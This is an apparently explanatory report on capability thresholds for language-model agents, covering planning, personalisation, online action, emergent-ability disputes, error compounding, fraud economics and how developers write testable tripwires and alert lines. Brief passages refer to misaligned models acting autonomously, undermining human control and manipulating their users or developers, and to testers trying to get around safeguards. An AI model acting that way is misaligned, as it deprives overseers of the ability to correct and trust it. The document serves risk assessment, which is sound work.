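# Capability thresholds for language-model agents: planning, personalisation and acting online for a user

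## The three skills and the claim made about them

A language model is a computer program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that takes in text and produces more text. A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions and receive the results as well as answer. Some writers on AI risk argue that these agents become much more consequential once they combine three skills: carrying out long plans, adapting to individual people, and acting online in a person's name. If the claim is right, a developer or government has reason to set a capability threshold, which is a stated level of ability at which it commits to do something different, such as holding back a release. Judging the claim requires defining the skills and examining the argument that combining them is dangerous.

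### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model can be turned into an agent without changing the model itself. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explain in a primer on language models that ordinary software interprets the model's output as commands, such as a click or a keystroke in a web browser, and executes them. This surrounding software, called the scaffold, also supplies the model's tools, memory, instructions and permissions.

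Suppose someone asks an agent to book a train. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model outputs some reasoning and then an action, such as a search for Friday departures. The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the text and sends the longer text back to the model, which outputs its next action. The cycle repeats until the job is done or the scaffold stops it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a repeating sequence of thought, action and observation.

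A model can take in only so much text at once, so for longer jobs the scaffold stores notes or files and feeds the relevant parts back. OpenClaw, the open-source agent platform that Jin and colleagues examine, keeps a record of earlier sessions, connects to WhatsApp, Slack and other messaging services, operates a browser, and accepts third-party add-ons. The scaffold also handles log-ins. The user can sign in personally, or the agent can hold the password or work in a browser where the user has already signed in.

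Two agents built on the same model can therefore differ greatly in ability. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, lists better scaffolds, prompts and tools among the inexpensive ways to improve a model's abilities after its main training. A finding that a model cannot book a flight applies only to that model in the scaffold tested.

### Planning, personalisation and acting online

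Arranging a trip from a single request requires all three skills. *Why You Should Care About AI Agents* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024), an article for the think tank the Future of Life Institute, compares how a chatbot and an agent would help. A chatbot can suggest an itinerary if the traveller types in dates, budget and preferences. A sufficiently powerful agent could take the dates from the traveller's calendar, infer their tastes from search history and social media, and book flights, hotels and restaurants with their payment details.

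Multi-step planning is choosing, carrying out and correcting a sequence of dependent actions towards a goal. In the trip example, the hotel dates depend on the flight, which may sell out halfway through. Correcting matters as much as choosing because errors compound. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the job, a job of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. A twenty-step booking succeeds about 36% of the time at 95% per step, and about 82% of the time at 99%. CSET's researchers gave such compounding as one reason why early agents were so unreliable. An agent that detects a failed step and tries another route can succeed more often than the formula implies.

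Personalisation means adapting what the system says or does to what it knows or infers about a particular person. For the traveller, this might mean an aisle seat and no early departures. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that avoids scheduling morning meetings for a user who is short of sleep. The person can also be someone other than the user, as when a fraudster has an agent tailor an email to one recipient, using what that recipient has posted online. Much of the worry about this skill concerns people who never asked for anything to be personalised to them.

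Acting online on a person's behalf means using websites, accounts, messages or payments with that person's authority. This authority distinguishes it from browsing. An agent can look up hotel prices without committing anyone to anything, but paying the deposit spends its user's money.

A system can have some of these skills without the others. A chatbot can plan a trip around someone's tastes without booking any of it, and a standing order pays the rent every month without planning. The three skills also differ from the way engineers usually divide up an agent, which Jin and colleagues give as planning, memory and tool use. Memory helps with personalisation, but an agent that writes software needs it too, whoever its user is. Tool use includes running a calculator as well as operating a bank account. Readers therefore can't tell from a product description that lists "memory and tools" whether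 the product can tailor a message to a stranger or spend money.

### Where the claim comes from

The three-part claim does not seem to originate in a single text. Its parts appeared separately, several within a few months of each other in 2023, and not all of the texts were about danger.

In February 2023, Chan, Salganik and colleagues, in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, named four characteristics that make a system more of an agent, particularly in combination. Two were long-term planning and directness of impact, the degree to which a system affects the world with no human in between. The others were pursuing a measurable objective and working without instructions on how to reach it. In March, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) counted the ability "to create and act on long-term plans" among the particularly concerning capabilities that more powerful models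 might develop. Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft had meanwhile been testing an early version of GPT-4. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, they listed planning, long-term memory and personalisation among its gaps, which they saw as shortcomings on the way to a more general intelligence. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), a taxonomy of the risks of personalised language models, dealt with personalisation alone.

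Of the three skills, planning appeared first in the safety literature. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) included long-horizon planning in a list of nine dangerous capabilities, alongside others such as cyber-offence and deception. To meet their demanding standard, a model should adapt its plans to unexpected obstacles or adversaries, and manage in unfamiliar settings without relying heavily on trial and error. Personalisation is not on the list, although persuasion and manipulation is a close match. Shevlane and colleagues left out browsing the internet because they considered it too generally useful, but they granted that it might matter.

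Gabriel and colleagues come closest to making the whole claim. They define an advanced assistant as an agent with a natural-language interface whose function is to plan and execute sequences of actions for a user, in line with that user's expectations. They treat personalisation as a core feature, and expect planning, memory and tool use to widen the scope for misuse. However, they expect the same of deeper reasoning and the handling of images and sound, and they name no point at which the risk jumps. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, also treat agency as a matter of degree. They consider a system more of an agent the more complex its goals and environment are, the more it plans and adapts independently, and the more directly it acts. Hastings-Woodhouse writes of a "step-change" in how people interact with the digital world, but expects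 the transition to happen subtly, as companies release models that handle slightly harder tasks each time.

### The argument, premise by premise

The claim is therefore a reconstruction from these authors' work, and none of them has endorsed all of it. It is roughly as follows.

1. A system that only produces text can do no more than its user manages to plan, aim and carry out.
2. Each of the three skills takes over one of those human steps. Planning takes over the plan, personalisation the study of the target, and acting online the execution.
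3. A system with all three lets one person do far more than before, or lets the model do it with no person involved.
4. A wide release, meaning one open to the general public, is hard to reverse.

If this is right, a developer should check whether a model has all three skills before releasing it widely, and be ready to change its release plans if the model has them.

The starting premise fairly describes many kinds of misuse. Toner and colleagues contrast a chatbot that advises a human hacker with a system that plans and carries out the intrusion itself. The chatbot's effect on the world depends entirely on what the hacker then does. But the premise is too strong as a general rule, because text can affect people directly, even when the model has no plan and no bank log-in. The UK government's paper cites an online study in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of an opinionated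 language model, and afterwards agreed with the model's opinion considerably more often.

There is reasonable support for the claim that the skills take over human work. Gabriel and colleagues point out that writing personalised content used to be slow and expensive, and the UK government expected AI to replace some of the human effort that limits the scale of cyberattacks. Often the skills will only reduce the work, however, since somebody may still have to check the result or approve a payment. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) divide the handover of control into grades. At the lowest grade, the model's output has no influence on what the program does next. At higher grades, the model picks which tool to use, then decides whether to continue and with what step, and at the highest it writes and runs new code of its own. They argue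 that risks to people grow with each bit of control the user gives up. They reached this conclusion by examining the values at stake at each grade, such as safety and privacy. They did not measure how much harm agents of each grade have caused, so their argument is better evidence that risk rises than of how much it rises.

The claim depends mostly on the combination of the three skills, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a fraudster spends ten minutes planning how to approach each victim, ten minutes studying the victim, and ten minutes writing and sending the messages. That allows two attempts an hour. Automating one step raises the rate to three, and automating two raises it to six. With all three automated, the fraudster's time is no longer the limit, and the remaining limits are the cost of computing and whatever obstacles banks and email providers put in the way. By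 the same reasoning, requiring a human to approve every message restores most of the original limit.

Shevlane and colleagues agree that the riskiest scenarios will involve several dangerous capabilities at once, but they left later research to determine which combinations matter most. They also observe that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply a skill that the model lacks. A model with two of the skills may therefore be more dangerous than it looks, because its user can provide the third. But a criminal group that can afford staff already has all three skills, so a model with all three would mainly save it money on wages.

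How hard a release is to reverse depends on its form. People can reach a hosted model only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor, restrict or withdraw it. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. The UK government notes in its paper that open release is permanent and that removing a model's safety features afterwards is relatively cheap. The House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024) adds that open models leave fewer options for recalling and fixing a harmful product. Access to a hosted model is reversible, though imperfectly, because others can train models on its answers. Researchers did this with OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 to make Alpaca, an open model without the same safety features. So the last premise holds almost fully for open-weight models and only partly for hosted ones. Openness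 also has benefits, and the UK government calls it essential for innovation and for wider safety research.

### Ability, tendency and opportunity

Shevlane and colleagues distinguish a model's capability for extreme harm from its propensity to cause it, two things that are easy to confuse. The UK government, discussing how people might lose control of AI, adds that the AI would also have to be given, or gain, some control over important systems, such as military or financial ones.

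Ability is what a system achieves when someone makes a serious effort to get its best performance. Tendency is what it does with that ability, including whether it refuses harmful requests and whether it causes harm that nobody asked for. Opportunity is what its surroundings allow, which depends on its accounts, money and tools, and on how closely people monitor it. For example, a model might be able to write and send a thousand tailored fraudulent emails but refuse to do so when asked, and it might also have no email account. When a person sets out to misuse a model, the harmful aim comes from the person, so the model's tendency matters mostly in whether it refuses.

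A company that hosts a model can work on all of these at once by training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious patterns of use and capping what the agent may spend. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train the refusals away and supply the accounts, so an assessment of such a model has to rest mostly on its ability.

Shevlane and colleagues suggest the cautious rule of treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. They use "extreme" to mean damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Many agents that can book a holiday or help with a fraud fall well short of that threshold.

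### Products in late 2026

By late 2026 companies were selling all three skills to ordinary consumers, to varying degrees. The travel site Agoda had launched an assistant in 21 countries that plans and books a trip within one chat, according to Post Today's *Agoda ส่ง AI Assistant ช่วยวางแผนและจองทริปครบในแชตเดียว* (2026). *ChatGPT can now ‘think’ and ‘act’ for you after a new update*, by Eadicicco for CNN, reported the launch of a ChatGPT agent mode that carries out actions for its user. In November Google began rolling out a Task mode for its Gemini assistant that telephones businesses, analyses utility bills and completes purchases under a spending cap, according to Newsroom America's report of Google's announcement. Personalisation went furthest in personal agents with access to a user's private life. In *Your AI agent will run your errands*, the journalist Mithun MK describes OpenClaw,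 Hermes and Gemini Spark reading their users' email and shopping for them. Acting online had been a narrower speciality not long before. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 deployed agents, seven of which focused on operating a browser or similar interface for jobs such as filling in forms, ordering and booking.

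## What would count as a step change

Hastings-Woodhouse expected a "step-change" to arrive through a series of releases, each handling slightly harder tasks than the last. Gradual progress can be consistent with a step change, because people use the phrase for three different events. The first is a jump in ability, where a model can do something that slightly weaker models could not do at all. The second is a jump in score, where a test result rises sharply, whether or not the underlying ability does. The third is a jump in consequences, where people start using a system very differently, or it starts doing much more harm, although the system has improved only a little.

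The difference matters for setting thresholds because a real jump in ability would make tests on last year's models a poor guide to this year's. A jump in score alone would be predictable with a better-designed test. A jump in consequences is harder to find by testing a model, because where it happens also depends on prices, wages and defences.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

A language model's loss, its average error at predicting text, falls smoothly as developers train larger models on more data. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected cases where performance on a particular task did not improve smoothly. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on three-digit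 addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) scored little better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had suggested.

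*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most reported jumps in model ability came from how the tests were scored. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability *p*. If the test gives a mark only when all five digits are right, and the errors are independent, the expected score is *p⁵*. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Small tests exaggerate the effect, since a model that succeeds 0.3% of the time will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

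Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on the GPT-3 family. When they scored the same arithmetic answers by how many digits needed correcting, the jump disappeared. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but added more questions, even the small models scored above chance. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures. They acknowledged that a model's errors are not really independent, but their curves still had the same shape as the published ones.

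Wei and colleagues had warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. They thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require every part of a long answer to be right. But multiple-choice marking is also all-or-nothing, since a model scores zero on a question until it gives the right option the highest probability. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored one family of models with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared too.

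Du, Zeng and colleagues reopened the question in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and maths word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. They rescored the two exam tests with continuous measures and still found the threshold. The Brier score began to change earlier, but they argue that this need not mean the model was getting better at the task.

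In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) give an account in which both camps seem partly right. They trained hundreds of small models of various sizes, changing only the random starting point within each size, and tested them on sums longer than any in their training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that could do the task and those that couldn't, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. A chart with one model per size can therefore show a sudden jump even when the odds of success change smoothly. The two groups remained when error was measured on a continuous scale. The odds did change abruptly at one point, a minimum size below which no model succeeded and just above which some succeeded very well.

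Timing also varies between training runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten runs at each of five model sizes. The same ability appeared suddenly but at different points in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. Each appearance coincided with the model learning which earlier words to draw on. Copying that pattern into a version of the model saved just before the jump recovered most of the ability.

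In a November 2026 survey in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure explains some jumps in capability but not all, and that nobody yet knows which jumps reflect a real change inside the model. The best evidence for real jumps comes from very small models and narrow skills such as repeating a string, so it provides little direct evidence about agents. It still gives developers a reason for caution, because a company usually trains one large model rather than hundreds, and a single run can produce a surprise even when the odds of gaining a skill change smoothly.

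*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests checking whether a claimed jump persists when the measure, test questions or prompt change, and whether a mechanism inside the model explains it. For example, a claimed jump in planning that disappears when partly correct plans receive credit would be a jump in the score rather than in planning ability.

### Chains of steps

All-or-nothing scoring is often right for agents, even though it can mislead people about arithmetic ability. If an agent books the right hotel but a flight on the wrong day, the traveller can't use most of the trip. A score that exaggerates the change in ability may therefore be a fair measure of the change in usefulness.

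Setting *pⁿ*, the chance of completing *n* steps that each succeed with probability *p*, equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length at which the agent succeeds half the time:

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

| Success per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | about 7 steps | 1 step |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 steps | about 10 steps |
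| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 steps | about 105 steps |

Cutting the per-step error rate to a tenth makes the feasible chain of steps about ten times longer. Improving per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it would make a 100-step job that usually fails usually succeed. The last column matters more for jobs like payments, where few people would accept a 50% chance of success.

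The formula assumes that every step is necessary and equally hard, that errors are independent, and that the agent never fixes one. In principle, fixing errors makes the largest difference. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine in ten of those errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its 50% length rises from 69 steps to about 693. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models an agent as on track, off track or permanently failed, and finds that long-run success depends mainly on how often the agent detects and recovers from errors. In 2,518 recorded runs that the study cites, agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own mistakes.

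When errors depend on each other, an agent can do better or worse on long jobs than the formula predicts. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on average because it fails every step in 1% of its runs and none in the rest. It then finishes 99% of jobs, however long they are. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which tested ten models on tasks of different lengths, found a case in the other direction. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which implies about 33.0% on tasks four times as long, but it managed 22.2%. The study attributes the gap to agents persisting in an error once they have made it. The average over all ten models, however, fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, where the same calculation gives about 34%, so a single exponent evidently doesn't describe all these models.

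Steps also differ in difficulty. Arbuzov (2025) argues in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that errors cluster at a few decision points. If only ten steps in a thousand-step job can go wrong, and each of those ten succeeds 99% of the time, the job succeeds about 90% of the time. But in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) found in four experiments with two open models that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt. So testing steps in isolation can overstate how well an agent will do them in sequence.

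Researchers have used data on real software tasks to study how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. If so, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, found a wider gap, with the 80% length between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% length. After later analyses, Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds.

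Ruiqi Zhao shows that such data can't establish this. If some tasks are easier than others, the agent's successes on long tasks will come mostly from the easy ones, and the average risk of failure will appear to fall even if it is constant within every task. The formula therefore helps show how small gains in reliability add up, but a developer who wants to know whether an agent can finish a 200-step job should test it on 200-step jobs.

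### A smooth fall in cost and a sudden change in use

Consequences can jump even when ability and scores both rise smoothly. In an invented example, a fraud succeeds on 0.5% of targets and takes $500 from each victim, so it earns an average of $2.50 per target. If studying and writing to each target costs $5 of labour, the fraudster loses $2.50 per target on average and has no reason to start. If that cost falls to $2, the fraudster makes an average of 50 cents per target and has a reason to write to as many people as possible.

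Suppose a fraud brings in $2.50 per target and costs $5, and better agents cut that cost by 20% a year. The cost falls to $4.00, $3.20, $2.56 and then $2.05. The fraud still loses six cents per target in the third year but makes 45 cents in the fourth, although the technology improved at its usual rate that year.

More generally, the fraud pays when *s* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *s* is the success rate, *L* the average loss per victim and *c* the cost per target. Planning and acting online mainly reduce *c*, by replacing labour. Personalisation can also reduce *c*, and it may raise *s*. At a success rate of 1%, the fraud would break even at the original cost of $5 per target.

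Real targets and fraudsters vary, which makes the jump less sudden. A fraudster with low wages may already find the fraud profitable, and wealthy targets may already be worth $5 of effort. A fall in cost from $5 to $2 makes targets worth between those amounts profitable, so the change is sudden only if many people fall in that range. Defences also affect profit. If banks stop half of the payments, the average take falls to $1.25 and the fraud loses money again at $2. A model's developer can measure some of what goes into *c* and *s*, but can't measure the banks' response by testing the model.

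### The case for slow effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest general case against expecting sudden consequences in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful applications and adopting them. Each takes time, and adoption is limited by how fast people and organisations can change. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned the factory around it, which took decades. In areas such as medicine, the need for safety slows adoption further. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

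They make a related argument about misuse. When a model is asked to write a persuasive email, the request often doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would put most of the defence outside the model, in email filters and similar protections. Many of these defences already exist, because people committed fraud long before language models.

This argument seems right about hospitals, courts and large companies, but less convincing about fraud. A hospital needs a system to be right nearly every time, while the fraudster in the example makes money even with a failure rate of 99.5%. Fraudsters also don't need a regulator's approval, and an update to a hosted model reaches all its users at once. But fraudsters still have to get messages past email providers and money out of banks, and those institutions can respond. How quickly they respond is an empirical question, and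 the answer may differ for each kind of harm.

### What the recent data can settle

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures: an index combining many tests, a maths index, and METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It fitted different curves to each measure and checked which best predicted later results. The best fit used separate trends for reasoning models, which produce intermediate reasoning before they answer, and for other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times faster. The fourth measure, a set of coding problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI cautions that the three accelerating measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check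 answers and developers have concentrated their training.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, suspects that part of this is a jump in scores rather than ability. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, just as reasoning models did. He estimates that tests released since then separate models of similar ability about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, so the same improvement could look larger. He calls this analysis far from conclusive. His broader objection, which is harder to answer, is that test scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined, but few people would believe that ability grew that much.

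Even an undisputed acceleration would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that AI methods can improve quickly. The two views differ about what happens after the methods improve, and the evidence on that is mixed. Lewis notes that time horizons rose from about one hour to about five over 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers first found a slowdown of about 20% and later a speed-up of about 20%, with many caveats. AI companies' revenue grew roughly exponentially, but effects on employment remained hard to discern. These figures fit slow diffusion fairly well. He also reports that some programmers have stopped writing code by hand. That is a large change in how they work, and it looks more like a jump in consequences, since the measured trend simply continued.

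For fraud, the most useful evidence would be the number of attempts and the losses per attempt, broken down by the size of the target and compared with the dates of model releases. If a fall in cost lets fraudsters break even on people who were previously not worth the effort, attempts on those people should rise rapidly within months. If institutions and defences determine how fast fraud grows, attempts might still rise, but losses should grow over years and differ widely between banks and countries with stronger and weaker protections.

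## Writing a threshold that a test can check

Figures on attempted frauds and losses come in only after people have started using a model. To make decisions before release, a developer needs a result it can get by testing the model, and it must decide in advance what that result would mean. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) calls an ability that triggers such a decision a "tripwire". Each tripwire belongs to an if-then commitment. If a model has the ability, the developer delays deployment or development until certain safeguards are in place. Karnofsky wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and disclosed in it that he is married to the president of the AI company Anthropic.

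### From a harm to a commitment

Starting from the harm takes longer than drawing a line on an existing test's scale, but it gives each later choice a reason. A threshold that starts from an existing test is about whatever that test happens to measure. The example here is long-form fraud, where a fraudster spends weeks winning someone's trust before asking for money. All the figures are invented.

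**A testable threshold describes the harm and who causes it.** For example, three people with ordinary computer skills and no staff might want to defraud as many people as they can, each working 2,000 hours a year. A skilled fraudster spends 40 hours on each target, one target in twenty pays, and the average loss is $20,000. The description has to include the people because a criminal organisation with plenty of staff would gain much less from the same agent. One of the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise specifies people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree.

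**The threshold should address the step that now limits the group.** The group has 6,000 hours a year, enough for 150 targets, of whom seven or eight pay a total of about $150,000. Labour is the obstacle. If the group could already reach plenty of victims but banks blocked nearly all the payments, an agent that was better at conversation would change little, and the threshold should be about moving money instead. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta plans to study current scams with experts to find the largest bottlenecks that AI could remove.

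**The ability that would remove the limit.** If an agent could do the 40 hours of work with no more than 15 minutes of human help, the group could start on 24,000 targets a year. Even if the agent completed only half of those cases, 600 people would pay and the group would take $12 million, 80 times as much as before. The agent needs all three skills for this, and it has to plan over a long period because what it writes in the sixth week has to fit what it wrote in the first. A scam that takes half an hour per victim doesn't require such long planning, since it can be split into many short, separate jobs.

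**Choosing an indicator.** Karnofsky recommends describing a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that someone could run within a year or so. Here, the agent would attempt simulated frauds of different lengths on informed volunteers, using a closed copy of messaging, social media and payment services. The indicator is the length of fraud, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the agent completes half the time with at most 15 minutes of help. Simpler tests can check for abilities the full task requires, such as keeping a false identity consistent over a thousand messages. An agent that fails these would almost certainly fail the full test, but one that passes them might still fail it. Passing the full test doesn't prove that the agent is dangerous in the real world, since volunteers are not real victims. Karnofsky thinks a developer should still assume a strong possibility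 that it has the dangerous ability, because no harder practical test is left to rule it out.

**Set an alert line below the threshold**, so that a model can't go from apparently safe to over the threshold between two tests.

**The developer should commit to a response in advance**, and can state it in the same unit as the threshold. For a hosted model, the developer might promise to release only if testers who try to get around its safeguards still have to put in at least ten hours of their own work per target. That would limit the group to 600 targets and about $600,000 a year, which is still four times what the group takes today. Stating the promise this way makes the developer admit that it accepts the increase. An open-weight release needs a stricter rule, because the group could remove the safeguards.

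A vague version of the same threshold might read: "If a model could significantly help malicious actors commit fraud at scale, we will apply appropriate safeguards." The two compare as follows.

| Element | Vague version | Version a test can check |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Malicious actors | Three people with ordinary computer skills and no staff |
| Harm | Fraud at scale | Long-form fraud taking about $12 million a year per group |
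| Obstacle | Not stated | 40 hours of skilled work per target |
| Ability | Significantly help | Does that work with at most 15 minutes of human help |
| Indicator | Not stated | Completes half of simulated 40-hour frauds |
| Alert line | Not stated | Completes half of simulated 12.6-hour frauds |
| Response | Appropriate safeguards | Hosted release only if misuse still takes ten human hours per target; no open-weight release |

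Two people could run any tests they liked and still disagree about whether a model had crossed a vaguely worded threshold. Karnofsky found similarly vague wording, such as "meaningfully improved assistance", in the frameworks that companies had published by 2024. He considered this tolerable while models were failing even easy tests, since they were then far from the threshold on almost any reading, but it stops being tolerable once models pass those tests.

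A precise threshold has drawbacks too. An agent that handles 38-hour frauds with 16 minutes of help falls below the threshold but is almost as harmful as one above it. The numbers also depend on guesses about success rates and losses, so a developer should publish the arithmetic with the threshold and redo it when better figures are available.

There is also a serious argument for leaving fraud out of such a scheme. Karnofsky looks for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of causing more than $100 billion. At $12 million each, over 800 groups would be needed to reach the lower figure. He uses fraud as his example of a harm that might fall short, because early cases could push banks to improve their detection before losses grew that large. But his underlying principle is that safeguards should prevent more damage than they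 cost. That cost depends heavily on how a model is released. Spending caps and identity checks on a hosted agent cost little enough to be justified for a harm well below $10 billion. Withholding an open-weight model costs its legitimate users far more, so it should require stronger evidence.

### Working out the alert line

Suppose the ability in question doubles every 3.6 months and the developer tests every six months. Between tests it grows by a factor of

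2^(6 / 3.6) ≈ 3.2

A model that reaches 13 hours today would have a successor at about 41 hours by the next test, which is past the threshold. The highest safe reading is therefore 40 / 3.2, or about 12.6 hours without rounding in between. In general, with a threshold *T*, a gap between tests *g* and a doubling time *d*, the alert line is

*A* = *T* / 2^(*g* / *d*)

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

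| Doubling time | Gap to cover | Growth over the gap | Alert line for a 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 6 months | 3.2 times | 12.6 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3 months | 1.8 times | 22.4 hours |
| 7 months | 6 months | 1.8 times | 22.1 hours |
| 3.6 months | 8 months | 4.7 times | 8.6 hours |

The last row is for a developer that needs two months after a test to get its safeguards ready. People tend to forget to allow for this time, but an alert is of little use if it leaves no time to act. If the test draws out only half of a model's best performance, the developer would need to halve the line again.

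Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that one round had finished three days late because its teams were still improving how they drew out the model's abilities. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. That's reasonable, but with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the alert line should also drop from 22.4 hours to 12.6. The earlier policy had also mentioned a sixfold safety buffer in the scale of training. Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence.

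The formula has the same weakness because it assumes steady growth. Claude Opus 4.6 had about two and a half times the time horizon of the model it replaced. A developer should therefore test every substantially new model as well as testing on schedule, and treat 12.6 hours as the highest defensible threshold rather than the right one.

Meta's framework has working examples of alert lines, including one for cyberattacks. Meta gives a model simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If the model stays below 75% in every category, Meta concludes that the risk is no more than moderate. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and holds back that deployment until harder, more realistic tests are done. The bar is lower than it sounds because, for a single challenge with independent attempts, a model needs only a 13% chance of success on each attempt to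 have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A low bar suits an alert line because the aim is to avoid missing anything. The provisional rating is also a good idea because it gives the developer a commercial reason to finish the harder tests.

Another of Meta's checkpoints, for the risk of losing control of AI, is whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. At the ratios METR found for earlier models, Opus 4.6's 719-minute time horizon implies that it completes tasks of two to three hours 80% of the time. So a leading model from early 2026 was already at or past this checkpoint. A checkpoint that every new leading model passes still ensures further testing, but no longer serves as a warning.

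### What the published frameworks cover

None of the main frameworks has a threshold for planning, personalisation and online action together. They may cover them separately, with planning under autonomy or automated AI research, personalisation under manipulation, and online action under cyber risk. The table shows whether five of the frameworks do this. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, as the latest. The OpenAI, Google DeepMind and EU entries describe the 2025 texts, which may have changed since.

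| Framework | Planning | Personalisation | Acting online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Automated research; misaligned systems acting autonomously | No threshold | No threshold |
| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Cyberattack campaigns; software and research tasks | Tailored phishing and scams, under cybersecurity | Running accounts and moving money, under cybersecurity |
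| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | AI self-improvement; long-range autonomy as a research topic | No tracked category | Cybersecurity |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Automated AI research; reasoning that could undermine human control | Harmful manipulation | Cybersecurity |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (July 2025) | Long-term planning, as a capability to assess; loss of control | Harmful manipulation, including personalised targeting | Cyber offence; computer use, as a capability to assess |

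The guess is mostly right for planning, though Meta also includes planning in cyber risk, where it looks for the ability to plan, adapt and carry out an intrusion from start to finish. The EU code names long-term planning but leaves each developer to define its own measurable risk levels.

Frameworks differ in how they treat personalisation. Google DeepMind and the EU cover it under manipulation. OpenAI used to track persuasion as a separate category but dropped it in the 2025 version of its framework, preferring to handle it through usage rules. Meta has no manipulation category and puts personalised deception under cybersecurity. Anthropic mentions manipulation in its policy mainly as something a misaligned model might do to its users or developers, which is a different problem from a fraudster using an obedient model to deceive strangers.

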